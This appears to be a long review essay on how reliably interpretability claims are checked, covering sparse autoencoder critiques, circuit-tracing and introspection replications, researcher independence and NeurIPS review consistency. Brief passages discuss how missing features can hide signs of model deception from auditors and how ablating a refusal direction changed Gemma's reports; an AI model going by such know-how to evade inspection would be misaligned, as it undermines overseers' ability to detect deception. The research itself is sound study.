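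Othello-GPT was a harder test, because probes had already shown that it represents each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty". In early 2024 a researcher on LessWrong trained a new version of the model and asked whether an SAE would find those features without labels.

The 64 squares and three labels gave 192 possible features to detect. The researcher scored each candidate detector by AUROC, the probability that it gives a higher value to a random position where the label applies than to one where it doesn't. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. Linear probes scored above 0.9 for 180 of the 192. Only nine of an SAE's 1,024 features scored above 0.9, and all nine detected empty squares. The SAE's best disc detector scored 0.86, for a corner, where discs can never flip.

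The researcher trained the SAE ten times from different seeds, and it repeatedly found the simpler features, concentrated near the centre and in the corners. He claimed that current SAE techniques may miss most of the features worth finding in a language model, even ones people could understand.

Commenters had many objections. One called the bold claims jarring and was particularly concerned that the encoder and decoder had to use the same weights. Another thought the SAE needed 10 or 100 times more data. The model was poor, since 5 percent of its moves were illegal, compared with 0.01 percent for the original Othello-GPT. The researcher also hadn't checked whether the model still played well when the SAE's output replaced its activations.

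He tried some of the suggestions. Separate weights helped a little, and an SAE on a middle layer found many more board features than one on the sixth of eight layers. He corrected the headline number from 9 to 33 of 180 and reworded the bold claims. He also explained that he had meant the "may" in his claim seriously, that his work was a single demonstration, and that he didn't want anyone to give up on SAEs.

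A group that had tried the same thing on the original Othello-GPT, with various dictionary sizes and sparsity penalties, then reported extremely similar results. Another commenter who used the original model rarely found the simple features in late layers but found more in the middle, so the quality of the new model can't explain the whole result. The comments had shown that settings mattered, since the count more than tripled, but 147 of the features were still missing.

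The commenters also disagreed about what the missing features meant. Some doubted that an SAE should find single squares at all. If runs of discs of one colour are common, the SAE may incur a smaller sparsity penalty by representing the run. Suppose two features have the directions $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ and are both active with strength 1. An SAE with both directions reconstructs the activation $(1,1)$ perfectly, with a total strength of 2. An SAE with the single direction $(1,1)/\sqrt{2}$ does the same with a strength of only $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$. If the two features usually occur together, merging them therefore reduces the sparsity penalty. One commenter proposed testing this by checking whether small combinations of SAE features could classify the squares.

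Merging would explain the shortfall, but the single squares would still matter, because researchers had already shown that changing the "mine" and "yours" directions changes the model's moves. A dictionary full of readable features can therefore leave out information that the model uses. Anyone who searches a model for signs of deception and finds no such feature can't tell whether the signs are absent or the dictionary missed them, and has no probe with the right answer to check against.

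### Readable features in random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, took up the null baseline on a much larger scale. They used Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters and trained SAEs on 100 million tokens of text for each. They compared five versions of every model:

| Version | What differs from the trained model |
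|---|---|
| Trained | Nothing |
| Re-randomized | Random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones |
| Re-randomized except embeddings | The same, but with the trained vectors for the tokens |
| Step 0 | The weights before any training |
| Control | Trained weights, but each token gets a new random vector every time it occurs |

For each SAE, they picked 100 features at random and had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model describe each feature from texts on which it was active. They then gave the model texts with some tokens marked and had it judge, from the description alone, whether the marked tokens were the ones on which the feature was active. A high AUROC means the description predicts the feature's behaviour.

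In the largest model, the scores for the trained version and the three random versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. The scoring procedure can therefore give low scores when tokens and activations have no stable link, but a model can score well without having learned anything. The gap between trained and random versions was wider in the smallest model. Heap and colleagues think this is consistent with Anthropic's result, since a one-layer model is smaller still.

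Part of the reason may be that a random layer preserves patterns in its input. Suppose the input is $x = Dz$, where $z$ is a list of features that are mostly zero and $D$ contains their directions. Multiplying by any weight matrix $W$ gives

$$Wx = (WD)z,$$

which has the same sparse features in new directions. An SAE could then recover patterns that were already in the text. Heap and colleagues also found signs in small experiments that random networks can make their inputs sparser, and they leave open which effect matters more.

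They did find a measure that separated the trained models from the random ones. For each feature, they calculated the entropy of its activity across tokens. A feature that responds only to "span" has an entropy of zero, while one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. In the trained models, entropy rose in later layers, as expected if features become more abstract. In the random models, it generally stayed lower and showed no such rise. But entropy isn't a direct measure of abstraction, since the control had high entropy only because its features responded to tokens without any pattern.

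### Two titles for the same experiment

Heap and colleagues first published this work as *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. A reader could easily conclude from that title that SAEs invent meaning where there is none. The revised title, which ICLR's 2026 listing also uses, is about the metrics instead: *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. The team writes in the revised text that SAEs trained on real models may well find meaningful features, but that high average scores don't prove it.

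Defenders of SAEs had drawn the same distinction in public. In the thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE = dead salmon news?* ("ELI5" means "explain like I'm five"), the poster guessed that SAEs made up half of mechanistic interpretability and thought it unlikely that so many talented people had been mistaken. The poster was treating the acceptance of SAEs as evidence for them, but researchers may have adopted SAEs for reasons that have little to do with whether the explanation is right, such as good tools and successful early demonstrations.

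The better replies were about the experiment. One commenter blamed the evaluation method and predicted that features from random networks would turn out to be much worse on inspection. Another pointed out that Anthropic had already tried random weights in 2023 and found many single-token features, which are the easiest to describe because "active on this token" predicts their behaviour almost perfectly. The same commenter noted that the paper's appendix sampled three features from random models and all were of this kind, and gave a feature that tracked position in the text as an example of what a random network wouldn't produce. The commenter still considered the paper a valid contribution because it tested many more layers than Anthropic had.

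The entropy results support the reply about single tokens. But accepting that reply also means accepting the paper's revised claim, because a score that rewards single-token features can't show that an SAE has found anything more interesting. Heap and colleagues aren't known to have answered the thread or explained the new title, so outsiders can't tell whether the comments influenced it.

Another proposed defence is that SAEs give consistent results. In a different discussion, a researcher reported that two SAEs trained on the same model from different seeds had an average dictionary similarity above 0.95, while SAEs trained on a real and a randomized model scored below 0.3 (the second figure was from memory). The comparison is less informative than it looks, because two unrelated networks have no reason to use the same directions, so their SAEs would disagree even if neither had found anything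 meaningful. A fair test would compare SAEs trained from two seeds on the same random network. High similarity between seeds isn't a general rule either. The title of Paulo and Belrose (2025) states that SAEs trained on the same data learn different features.

Work on chess supports the defenders more strongly. Heap and colleagues acknowledge that Karvonen and his co-authors used SAEs to extract considerably more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Researchers can check chess features against the board, so they don't need a language model's description. Heap and colleagues reply that language differs from chess because its concepts are already rare in the data and might survive a random network more easily.

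### Autoencoders that are partly random

Training an SAE on a random network shows what the SAE finds when the model has learned nothing. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) instead kept the model and prevented parts of the SAE from learning. They also tested SAEs on artificial data for which they knew the right answer.

The artificial data had 3,200 features in only 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. Korznikov and colleagues measured reconstruction by explained variance,

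$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\lVert x - \mathbb{E}[x]\rVert^2},$$

which is 0 for an SAE that always returns the average activation and 1 for a perfect one. In the more realistic of two settings, some features were active about once in 16 examples and others once in 300,000. The SAEs explained 71 percent of the variance, but three of the four designs recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the features. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43 percent.

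The SAEs explained 71 percent of the variance but recovered only 9 percent of the features, mostly the most common ones. With these frequencies, the most common 9 percent of features account for almost 60 percent of all activity, so an SAE could explain most of the variance while missing nearly all the rare features. This is a serious weakness if the rare features are the ones that matter, as they might be in a search for dangerous behaviour.

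In the other setting, every feature was equally common, which makes it better evidence that good reconstruction doesn't imply the right features. The same three designs explained about 67 percent of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. BatchTopK, for example, found 3 of 3,200. TopK, which allows a fixed number of active features for every example, found 99.9 percent. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that this stricter rule leaves less room for alternative solutions. So SAEs can find the true features under favourable conditions, but we can't tell from explained variance whether they have.

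For the second experiment, the team trained SAEs with 73,728 features each on Google's Gemma-2-2B. It compared ordinary SAEs with three baselines whose starting directions were random:

| Version | What training can change | Explained variance | Predicting a concept | Editing a fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | Everything | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | The encoder, and small changes to the decoder's directions | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
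| Frozen decoder | The encoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | The decoder and the thresholds for activity | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

These are results for BatchTopK on one layer. "Predicting a concept" is the accuracy of a classifier that uses only the most relevant feature to recognize a concept such as sentiment or a programming language. Guessing gives 0.50. "Editing a fact" means moving some feature strengths from one word to another, for instance from "Tokyo" to "Paris", so that the model places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language spoken there. The score combines how often the intended fact changes and how often the others stay the same.

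The abstract reports that the baselines match trained SAEs in interpretability (0.87 and 0.90), prediction (0.69 and 0.72) and editing (0.73 and 0.72), though "close" is a fairer description than "match". The 0.69 comes from the frozen decoder and the 0.73 from the soft-frozen one, and neither matches the trained SAE on both prediction and editing. Korznikov and colleagues ran 30 statistical comparisons for each measure, across layers and models. Trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 for explained variance, 21 for prediction and 20 for editing.

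The interpretability score depends on when a feature is active, which the encoder determines. In both decoder baselines the encoder can still learn, so a feature can respond to a real concept even if its decoder direction is mostly random. The relevant baseline is the frozen encoder, and only about 30 percent of its features scored above 0.7. In this experiment, the score therefore does distinguish learned from random activity.

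Even the soft-frozen directions can learn more than the name suggests. Training keeps each direction $d$ at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point $r$. If $c$ is the direction of a concept, at right angles to $r$, then

$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,c$$

satisfies this rule and has a similarity of 0.6 with the concept. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of any starting point lying within reach of a given feature is less than $10^{-315}$. That rules out close alignment, but not partial alignment.

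Their best answer to this objection is an experiment with a stricter limit of 0.95, which capped the similarity with $c$ at about 0.31. The editing score fell only to 0.68 and the prediction score to 0.64, so both scores depend surprisingly little on whether the directions are right. The editing scores may be high partly because the test trains a selection over tens of thousands of features and can therefore search for a combination that works, a weakness similar to one in subspace patching.

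Like Heap's team, Korznikov and colleagues narrowed their claim. The February 2026 abstract of *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* reported 9 percent recovery without singling out TopK, and concluded that SAEs "do not reliably decompose models' internal mechanisms". A short summary on the same page described SAEs as barely better than random baselines. The revised abstract reports 7 to 9 percent for three of four designs and concludes that current metrics can't be used to establish that features are meaningful. The team now calls the paper a critique of evaluation methods and "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". ICML lists the paper with the revised abstract. As with Heap's paper, there is no public explanation for the change.

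### Scores that depend on the scorer

If the usual scores can't settle the question, researchers need better ones. Audits have found more problems with those in use. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin tested SAEBench, the field's standard set of SAE evaluations. He checked how much each score changed between repeated runs on the same SAE, whether it tracked the truth on artificial data, and whether it distinguished better SAEs from worse ones during training. Two metrics failed more than one of these tests at their standard settings, and Chanin advises against using them for SAEs. Others were noisier than researchers had assumed.

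In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues varied the automated procedure in which one language model describes a feature and another scores the description. Across four metrics and two models, they found that the scores depended too much on choices in the procedure to reflect stable properties of the features. A replication that uses a different procedure could therefore disagree with the original even if the features were equally good. If it used the same procedure, the results could agree because of the shared procedure rather than the features.

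The LessWrong post *sae reconstruction errors are empirically pathological* used a null baseline to show another way a good score can mislead. An SAE's reconstruction $\hat{x}$ lies some distance $\varepsilon$ from the true activation $x$. The test replaces $x$ with either $\hat{x}$ or a random point at the same distance, then measures how much the model's predictions change. If the SAE kept the information the model uses and lost only noise, its errors should change the predictions less than random ones. They changed them about 2 to 4.5 times more, in every layer. Two SAEs with the same reconstruction error could therefore differ greatly in how well they preserve the model's behaviour. The post makes its conclusion conditional on others replicating the result.

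In January 2026, Ronge and colleagues repeated Anthropic's later work on large models using Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from Meta. They reproduced feature extraction and steering but found them fragile. On a yes-or-no judgment, the study replicated the original. The fragility matters more to a developer who wants to control a model with a feature, because the feature has to work beyond the example chosen for a demonstration.

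Researchers also disagree about steering. AxBench, a 2025 benchmark, found that simple baselines outperform SAEs. In response, a later paper reported that SAEs can outperform simple baselines. *Methodological disaster zone*, a page of rap lyrics about interpretability on a Stanford website, presents the two papers as an exchange. Their titles are compatible because the better method can depend on the setup, so a user would need to know which setup resembles her own.

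### How laboratories changed their use of SAEs

In 2023, Bricken and colleagues wrote optimistically that much of mechanistic interpretability now depended on a difficult engineering and scaling problem. The large companies acted on this view. Anthropic trained SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, OpenAI trained them on GPT-4, and Google DeepMind released a large collection for its Gemma 2 models. These expensive projects are strong evidence of acceptance, but they came before anyone had compared the usual scores with those from random networks of similar size.

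In March 2025, Google DeepMind's team published negative results for SAEs on practical tasks and announced in the post's title that it was "deprioritising" SAE research. In its main test, ordinary linear probes were better than probes built on SAE features at spotting harmful requests. Nanda, who had replicated Anthropic's first results in 2023, co-wrote the post. He didn't need to retract his replication, because it hadn't tested whether SAEs outperform simpler tools. The negative results don't refute the explanation either, since an SAE could describe a model's features correctly and still do worse than a probe trained on labels for that exact task.

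Later in 2025, the same team published its "pragmatic vision for interpretability", which proposes judging methods by whether they help with concrete tasks. This makes disputes about the true units of a model less urgent, because a researcher can use an SAE where it beats simpler methods, whatever its features turn out to be. Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, had also begun to diversify, moving towards methods that analyse a model's weights instead of its activations. A commenter in the dead salmon thread welcomed this move but defended SAEs against Heap's paper.

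Researchers still use SAEs. Chanin still calls them a core tool for interpreting language models, and Neuronpedia hosts dictionaries from many groups. The Hugging Face page for *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* lists related papers from 2026, including one that applies SAEs to diffusion language models, which don't generate text strictly from left to right, and others that propose new designs. Circuit tracing relies on related dictionaries. Researchers who use SAEs to generate hypotheses can tolerate many false leads if they test each one separately. The doubts are more serious for anyone who treats a feature's label as a fact about the model, or who takes a missing feature as a sign that the model lacks the concept.

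## Who is able to check a claim, and how independent are they?

Anyone with enough computing power can train an SAE on an open-weight model such as Gemma or Llama, but Claude is a closed model. Outsiders can ask it questions but can't read or change its activations, so only Anthropic can rerun an experiment on its internals. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) mention in a footnote to *Can LLMs Introspect?* that this restriction kept them from directly repeating the study of Claude they were criticizing, so they tested their objection on four open-weight models instead.

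### What a test on another model can show

If a result about Claude does not appear in an open model, the original result may be wrong, the two models may differ, or the replicators may have made a mistake. The open model was trained differently and is usually smaller, and the replicators often have to change the prompts to suit it.

Suppose a reader gives a result about Claude a 50 percent chance of being right. A replication will find the effect 90 percent of the time if the open model has it, and will seem to find it 5 percent of the time if not. If Claude lacks the effect, assume the open model does too. The reader's belief then depends on how likely the open model is to share an effect that Claude has:

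| Chance that the open model shares the effect | Belief after a success | Belief after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 94% | 16% |
| 30% | 86% | 42% |

In both rows, a successful replication is good evidence for the claim, but a failed one is weak evidence against it unless the models are alike. The 5 percent figure is optimistic for a replication without controls. Even a well-controlled success does not show how often the effect occurs in Claude or in which layers.

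Researchers can learn more from a failed replication by testing several sizes of one model, or copies saved at different points in training, to see whether the effect appears as conditions approach those of the original study. They can also try the method on a task whose answer is already known.

### Circuit tracing on open models

In 2025, Anthropic published two papers on tracing how Claude 3.5 Haiku gets from a prompt to an answer. The method relies on transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict an MLP's output from its input instead of reconstructing an activation. An MLP is the part of a layer that processes each token position separately. A transcoder makes its prediction using a few features from a large dictionary. Anthropic used cross-layer transcoders, whose features can also contribute to the outputs of later MLPs.

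The researchers then draw an attribution graph for a single prompt. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the likely next tokens, and error nodes, which stand for whatever the transcoder failed to predict. Each connection shows how much one node directly contributes to another. After they remove the weakest nodes and connections, the remaining graph is a hypothesis about the circuit, which they can test by changing features and watching the output.

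Later that year, 18 researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind described their work with the method on open models. *The Circuits Research Landscape* (Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) reports that there were already three new implementations: one by participants in the Anthropic Fellows programme, one by EleutherAI, and one that Goodfire used internally.

One of their graphs shows how the small model Gemma-2-2B completes "The state containing Dallas has its capital in". Features for Texas activate first, then features that promote the word "Austin". The graph also contains shortcuts that run straight from Dallas to Austin, so the two-hop and shortcut explanations can both be partly right about the same answer. In Llama-3.2-1B, the method found features that help the model read fragments such as "Because the suspect changed the file", where "the file"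 may or may not be the object of "changed". Changing these features altered how the model continued the sentence, which is causal evidence for their role.

Lindsey and colleagues write that the replications reproduced many of the original findings. They give examples instead of a count, so readers can't tell how many of the ten case studies on Claude have a counterpart in an open model. They also acknowledge that the mechanisms in small models were often less exciting. None of their examples involves planning, one of the more striking things Anthropic had reported in Claude.

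The method also missed structure that other researchers had found. Kantamneni and Tegmark had presented evidence that language models place numbers along a helix and add them using trigonometry. The attribution graphs for addition show what look like entries in a lookup table, with separate features for particular combinations of inputs. Lindsey and colleagues think the transcoders break up the helix because training rewards them for preserving information but not its geometry. Each graph also covers only one prompt, so it can show how a model adds 57 and 39 but not directly how it adds numbers in general. In many cases, the error nodes took up so much of the graph that the researchers couldn't trace the circuit.

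The released tools made the method available to people who could not have built it. Storing the activations of a small Llama model on a billion tokens takes more than 130 terabytes, so many outsiders need ready-made transcoders as well as code. The collaboration released both, and added a page on Neuronpedia where visitors can make graphs without running anything themselves. Visitors had made over 7,000 graphs by the time of the report. That count is evidence that people used the method, but it doesn't measure how many of the graphs are right.

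The open models also let the collaborators test the method's design. They scored each graph by how much of its influence comes from the prompt rather than from error nodes. Training one transcoder further to match the original model's predictions improved the match but slightly lowered this score, from 0.723 to 0.705.

### A mechanism with a known answer

Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* describes a test on GPT-2 small, where the researchers could compare the graph with earlier work. Michael Hanna and two colleagues had partly worked out in 2023 how this model completes "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a later year. Certain neurons raise the scores of years after the starting year and lower the scores of earlier years.

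Goodfire's researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder with 589,824 features and made a graph for this one prompt. For each of the ten likeliest answers, they took the 16 features with the most influence. They then calculated how much each feature $f$ raises or lowers the score of a possible year $t$:

$$\text{effect}(f,t) = \Big(\sum_{i \ge \ell} a_f\, d_{f,i}\Big) \cdot u_t.$$

Here $a_f$ is the feature's activation, $d_{f,i}$ is the direction it writes at layer $i$, $\ell$ is the layer where the feature starts, and $u_t$ is the direction that determines the score of $t$. They repeated this for about 100 starting years.

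They did find features that promote later years, but some depended much less on the starting year than Hanna's neurons did. The feature with the most influence on "18" promoted years after about 12, and especially after 60, whatever the starting year, so it would promote 1762 as the end of a war that began in 1790. Another feature affected the answer only when the starting year was 1711. A third, the 14th most influential of 137, promoted small numbers, which is the opposite of what the task requires. A fourth promoted even years after odd ones, and was also active on the "and" in "pros and cons".

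Goodfire concluded that these results validate the method's ability to find interesting structure. That is fair if the aim is to find features that matter for the task. The results show less clearly that the method recovered the mechanism, since someone with only the graph might have described a collection of special cases instead of a general comparison. The team suggests that choosing features from many prompts might give a cleaner picture. It also selected the published examples by hand and did not test them by intervention. Hanna's account is only partial, so the difference between it and the graph could come from a fault in either. With Claude, there would have been no earlier account to compare with the graph.

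### Repeating the introspection experiment

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, first published by Anthropic in October 2025, Lindsey (2026) tested whether Claude can notice a change in its own activations. To get a direction for "bread", he recorded Claude's activations after "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for other words. He told Claude that he would inject a "thought" in half of the trials, added the direction to its activations, and asked whether it detected a thought and what the thought was about. To succeed, Claude had to give a coherent answer that said yes and then named the concept.

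With the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded in about 20 percent of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, no released model claimed to detect anything. Lindsey also injected the same directions while asking unrelated questions whose answer is no, and Claude didn't say yes more often. He called the ability highly unreliable and suggested that a mechanism for detecting anomalies might explain it.

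*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on two of the largest open-weight models. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) mainly studied Gemma 3 27B. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) used a smaller Qwen model and stopped the injection before asking the question. A LessWrong post, *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B*, reported no successes.

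| Check | Model | Claimed to detect an injection | Also named the concept | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey | Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | – | About 20% | 0 of 100 |
| Lederman and Mahowald | Qwen3-235B | 4–54%, depending on layer | 1–14% | 0 of 30 |
| Lederman and Mahowald | Llama 3.1 405B | 4–32%, depending on layer | 1–13% | 0 of 50 |
| Macar and colleagues | Gemma 3 27B | 11% at half the usual strength | 5% | 0% |
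| Pearson-Vogel and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 0.3%, or 40% after a text arguing that AI introspection is possible | Measured differently | Up 0.6 points with the text |
| *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* | Llama 3.1 405B | – | 0 of 400 | 0 of 80 |

These rates aren't directly comparable. Lederman and Mahowald left incoherent responses out of their percentages, and for Llama they kept only injection strengths at which detection reached at least 25 percent in the best layer. Zero false alarms in 30 trials is also consistent with a true false-alarm rate of almost 10 percent.

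The two results for Llama 405B may not conflict, because the failed replication tested only layers 70 to 100, and Lederman and Mahowald found the most detection at layer 30 and the least at layer 70. The failed attempt also used just two concepts, "love" and "all caps", and a compressed version of the model, because its author couldn't afford more. Running 400 trials doesn't make up for testing so few concepts. If Llama could always detect a fifth of all concepts and never the rest, two randomly chosen concepts would both fail 64 percent of the time, however many trials were run. The evidence is too weak to support the author's claim to have refuted the idea that large models can generally introspect after training as assistants, but it does show that the effect is easy to miss.

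A model's training can also prevent it from reporting what it detects. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, researchers removed a direction associated with refusal from Gemma's activations, which raised its detection of injected concepts from 11 to 64 percent and its false alarms from 0 to 7 percent. They also tested OLMo, whose developers release copies from each stage of training. OLMo could tell injected trials from ordinary ones only after a late stage that taught it to prefer some responses over others. A failure on a model with different late training is therefore weak evidence against the result for Claude. *Training Introspective Behavior* (2025) describes a small model that was successfully trained to report injected concepts, so a successful replication can also come from the replicators' own training.

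### What the models may be detecting

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel point out that in Lindsey's experiment, something is unusual in every trial with an injection. They added "gaslight" trials, in which the prompt pushes the model towards a concept without any injection. All four open models often called these injections, even when told to distinguish the two. This suggests the models notice that something is odd, but not that someone has changed their activations.

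Lederman and Mahowald reach a related conclusion about content, that Qwen detects a disturbance and the continuing injection then pushes it towards the right word. When Qwen detected an injection but named the wrong concept, its answer was "apple" 75 percent of the time. If it could partly read the injected concept, its mistakes should have been related to that concept. When the researchers stopped the injection at the end of the prompt, Qwen detected it about as often as before but, at later layers, mentioned the right concept less often.

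Pearson-Vogel and colleagues disagree, because after the injection had stopped, their model recovered some information about which of nine concepts they had injected. With the helpful text, it recovered 1.05 of the roughly 3.17 bits needed for perfect identification. Lederman and Mahowald reply that the injection can leave traces without the model using them to introspect.

*Introspection or entropy?*, a LessWrong post about 14 open models, proposes that an injection simply makes a model less sure of any answer. Averaged over the models, injections shifted answers towards "yes" about as much on questions such as "Is the Earth flat?" as on the introspection question. Lindsey's control could have found nothing because such a shift barely changes the probability of "yes" when a model starts out confident of "no". If an injection raises the logit of "yes" minus the logit of "no" from −10 to −6,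 the probability of "yes" rather than "no" is still only 0.25 percent. The same rise from −2 to 2 takes that probability from 12 to 88 percent.

Individual models differed widely from the average, with some shifting much more on the introspection question and others much less. Lederman and Mahowald also found that injections mostly pushed Qwen and Llama away from "yes" on unrelated questions. Uncertainty alone should rarely make a model say yes more than half of the time, but Gemma said yes in 66 percent of trials with the concepts it detected best. In a reply to the post, a member of Pearson-Vogel's team pointed out that the post's code kept the injection active while the model answered, unlike the team's own experiment. The explanation may therefore fit some versions of the experiment better than others.

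Singh and colleagues acknowledge that Lindsey defines introspection by what the model can do, and that they are criticizing a stronger reading. Lindsey says he did not directly demonstrate an internal representation of the model's own state. His measurements could therefore be correct even if "introspective awareness" is a misleading name for what he measured.

Anthropic isn't known to have run the gaslight test on Claude. In the comments on the failed replication, its author and a commenter agreed that a decisive test would have to use Claude, and the author noted that only someone at Anthropic could run it. Outsiders can still design such a test and say in advance which result would change their minds, so Anthropic wouldn't set the standard of success even though it would control the data.

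### Connections between authors and checkers

In the acknowledgments, Lindsey thanks eight outside readers of drafts, including Lederman, Patrick Butlin and Robert Long, and credits Derek Shiller with inspiring a control experiment added in a revision. Butlin, Long and Shiller later co-wrote one of the commentaries on the workspace claim. Lederman and Mahowald, in turn, thank Lindsey for discussions.

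Contact with outside critics clearly improved this paper, as it did the workspace paper. People who know a method well can also find faults that a stranger would miss. But authors may choose readers who already accept the general approach, and readers may soften their criticism to keep getting drafts. No known study has measured either effect in interpretability.

The circuit-tracing collaboration was even less independent. Four of the joint report's 18 authors had co-written both of Anthropic's original papers. Emmanuel Ameisen, the lead author of one of those papers, helped write the summary of what the replications found, as did Hanna, whose earlier work supplied the known mechanism in GPT-2. The group was well qualified to find errors and described several serious limitations, but it wasn't an outside panel.

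Macar and colleagues' study of introspection, which Lindsey and Ameisen co-authored, came partly from the Anthropic Fellows programme. Nanda replicated the workspace experiments on Qwen with two researchers he supervises. People also move between groups. Hoagy Cunningham replicated Conjecture's early SAE work and later co-authored both of Anthropic's circuit-tracing papers. Tom McGrath commented on *Toy Models of Superposition* while at DeepMind and later worked on circuit tracing at Goodfire. Excluding everyone with such connections would exclude many of the people who understand the methods best.

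In the introspection case, researchers' distance from Anthropic doesn't neatly predict their conclusions. Singh's team at New York University doubts that the models introspect. Pearson-Vogel's team, also outside Anthropic, thinks that Qwen has a hidden ability to introspect. Lederman had read Lindsey's draft, yet his paper with Mahowald argues that the models usually can't tell what researchers injected. Five or six studies are too few to show whether connections to Anthropic affected the conclusions.

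Besides acquaintances, different authors can share code and grading models. Lederman and Mahowald built on code by Neev Parikh, who had already replicated Lindsey's experiment, so an error in that code could affect both replications. They used an Anthropic model, Claude 3 Haiku, to grade the responses and found it sometimes too lenient when judging whether a response named the right concept. Lindsey's experiment and the failed replication also used Claude models as graders. Researchers at another university who don't know the original team may therefore still depend on that team's model to grade the responses.

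Sometimes the most useful criticism comes from the replicators themselves. Lederman and Mahowald asked Qwen whether another model had received an injection. At many layers, Qwen answered yes about as often as when they asked about Qwen itself, but at some layers it answered yes much less often. An earlier version of their paper treated that difference as evidence that Qwen had direct access to its own state. They later found that a longer prompt reduced yes answers even when the question was about Qwen, and they explain in an appendix why they lost confidence in their earlier reading. As far as the paper shows, neither Lindsey nor a reviewer prompted the correction.

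### Which claims attract checks

The introspection claim was exciting, easy to explain and testable on a small model with little compute, and at least seven related studies and posts followed within about eight months. By contrast, when the circuit-tracing report appeared, nobody had yet reproduced two newer extensions of the method on open models, including one that traces how attention moves information. Reproducing them may have needed only more time and engineering, but an unexciting result that requires compute-intensive transcoders could go unreplicated for much longer.

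Replications also cover some experiments within a paper more than others. Most of the introspection replications concentrate on the first of Lindsey's four experiments, in which Claude reports an injected thought. In another, Lindsey put an unrelated word into Claude's previous reply, and Claude called it an accident. Claude was more likely to accept the word as intended if he had also injected that word's direction into earlier activations. A successful replication of the first experiment is little evidence about this effect, because Lindsey found that the effect depended on a different layer.

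No complete list of replication attempts exists. A commenter on a post by vgel (Pearson-Vogel's name on LessWrong) linked to replications by Macar and Parikh and said it seemed worth keeping track of them somewhere. Some of this work later becomes much easier to find than a comment with a link to someone's code. In *Latent introspection and other open source introspection*, vgel, Vaněk and colleagues explain that they extended a blog post into their paper, *Latent Introspection*, which ICML lists on its website.

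Some failed replications get posted, as the Llama and GPT-2 cases show, but nobody knows what share. Someone who gets no effect from a small model may blame the model or a bug and move on, especially without the money to rule out either. Someone who gets a striking success has more reason to write it up. The published attempts could therefore make a result look more reliable than it is. They could also make a famous claim look less reliable than it is, because a failure to reproduce it attracts attention.

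Reputation affects which checks people see. Anthropic published Nanda's comments with its workspace paper, while the failed test on GPT-2 appeared elsewhere, where only readers who looked for it would find it. Nanda's comments deserved attention for their content, so this doesn't show that his name alone made the difference. Readers can't rerun every experiment, so it makes sense to give more weight to someone who has found real errors before. But a good record helps little when that person is guessing about something nobody has tested, such as why a test failed on Qwen. No known study has measured how much a commenter's name changes the way researchers judge a criticism of an interpretability claim. Researchers could test this by showing readers the same comment under different names.

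## How reliable is formal review by comparison?

NeurIPS reviewers aren't supposed to know who wrote a paper, so a famous name should count for less with them than in a forum thread. But authors may post a preprint under their own names before submitting, and many interpretability researchers do. Reviewers who follow the field will therefore recognize some papers, even though NeurIPS forbids them to search for the authors.

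NeurIPS measured the consistency of formal review in 2014 and 2021 by having two committees independently judge the same papers. Nobody seems to have run a similar test on open commentary, for example by giving one preprint to two separate groups of experts and comparing their objections. The NeurIPS results look bad, but commentary might be no more consistent.

### Two committees for the same paper

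Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, describe the first experiment, which they ran as the conference's chairs. They picked about a tenth of the 1,678 submissions at random and split both the reviewers and the area chairs into two groups. Area chairs are senior researchers who oversee the reviews of a batch of papers and recommend decisions. Authors whose papers were in the experiment had to answer two sets of reviews.

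Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment on a larger scale in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*. They sent copies of a random tenth of the 2021 submissions to two separate committees, without telling the committees that a copy existed.

| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with two verdicts | 166 | 882 |
| Both committees accepted | 22 | 99 |
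| Only one accepted | 43 | 203 |
| Neither accepted | 101 | 580 |
| Share of split decisions | 26% | 23% |
| Share expected from random decisions | 38% | 35% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49% | 51% |

The random figures come from a simple calculation. If two committees each accept a share $a$ of papers by lottery, they split with probability

$$2a(1-a).$$

In 2021 the committees accepted 22.7 percent of the copied papers on average. Two committees choosing at random at that rate would disagree on 35.1 percent of the papers, and each would reject 77 percent of the papers the other accepted. The actual committees rejected 51 percent of the papers the other accepted. They disagreed about a third less often than chance would predict on both measures.

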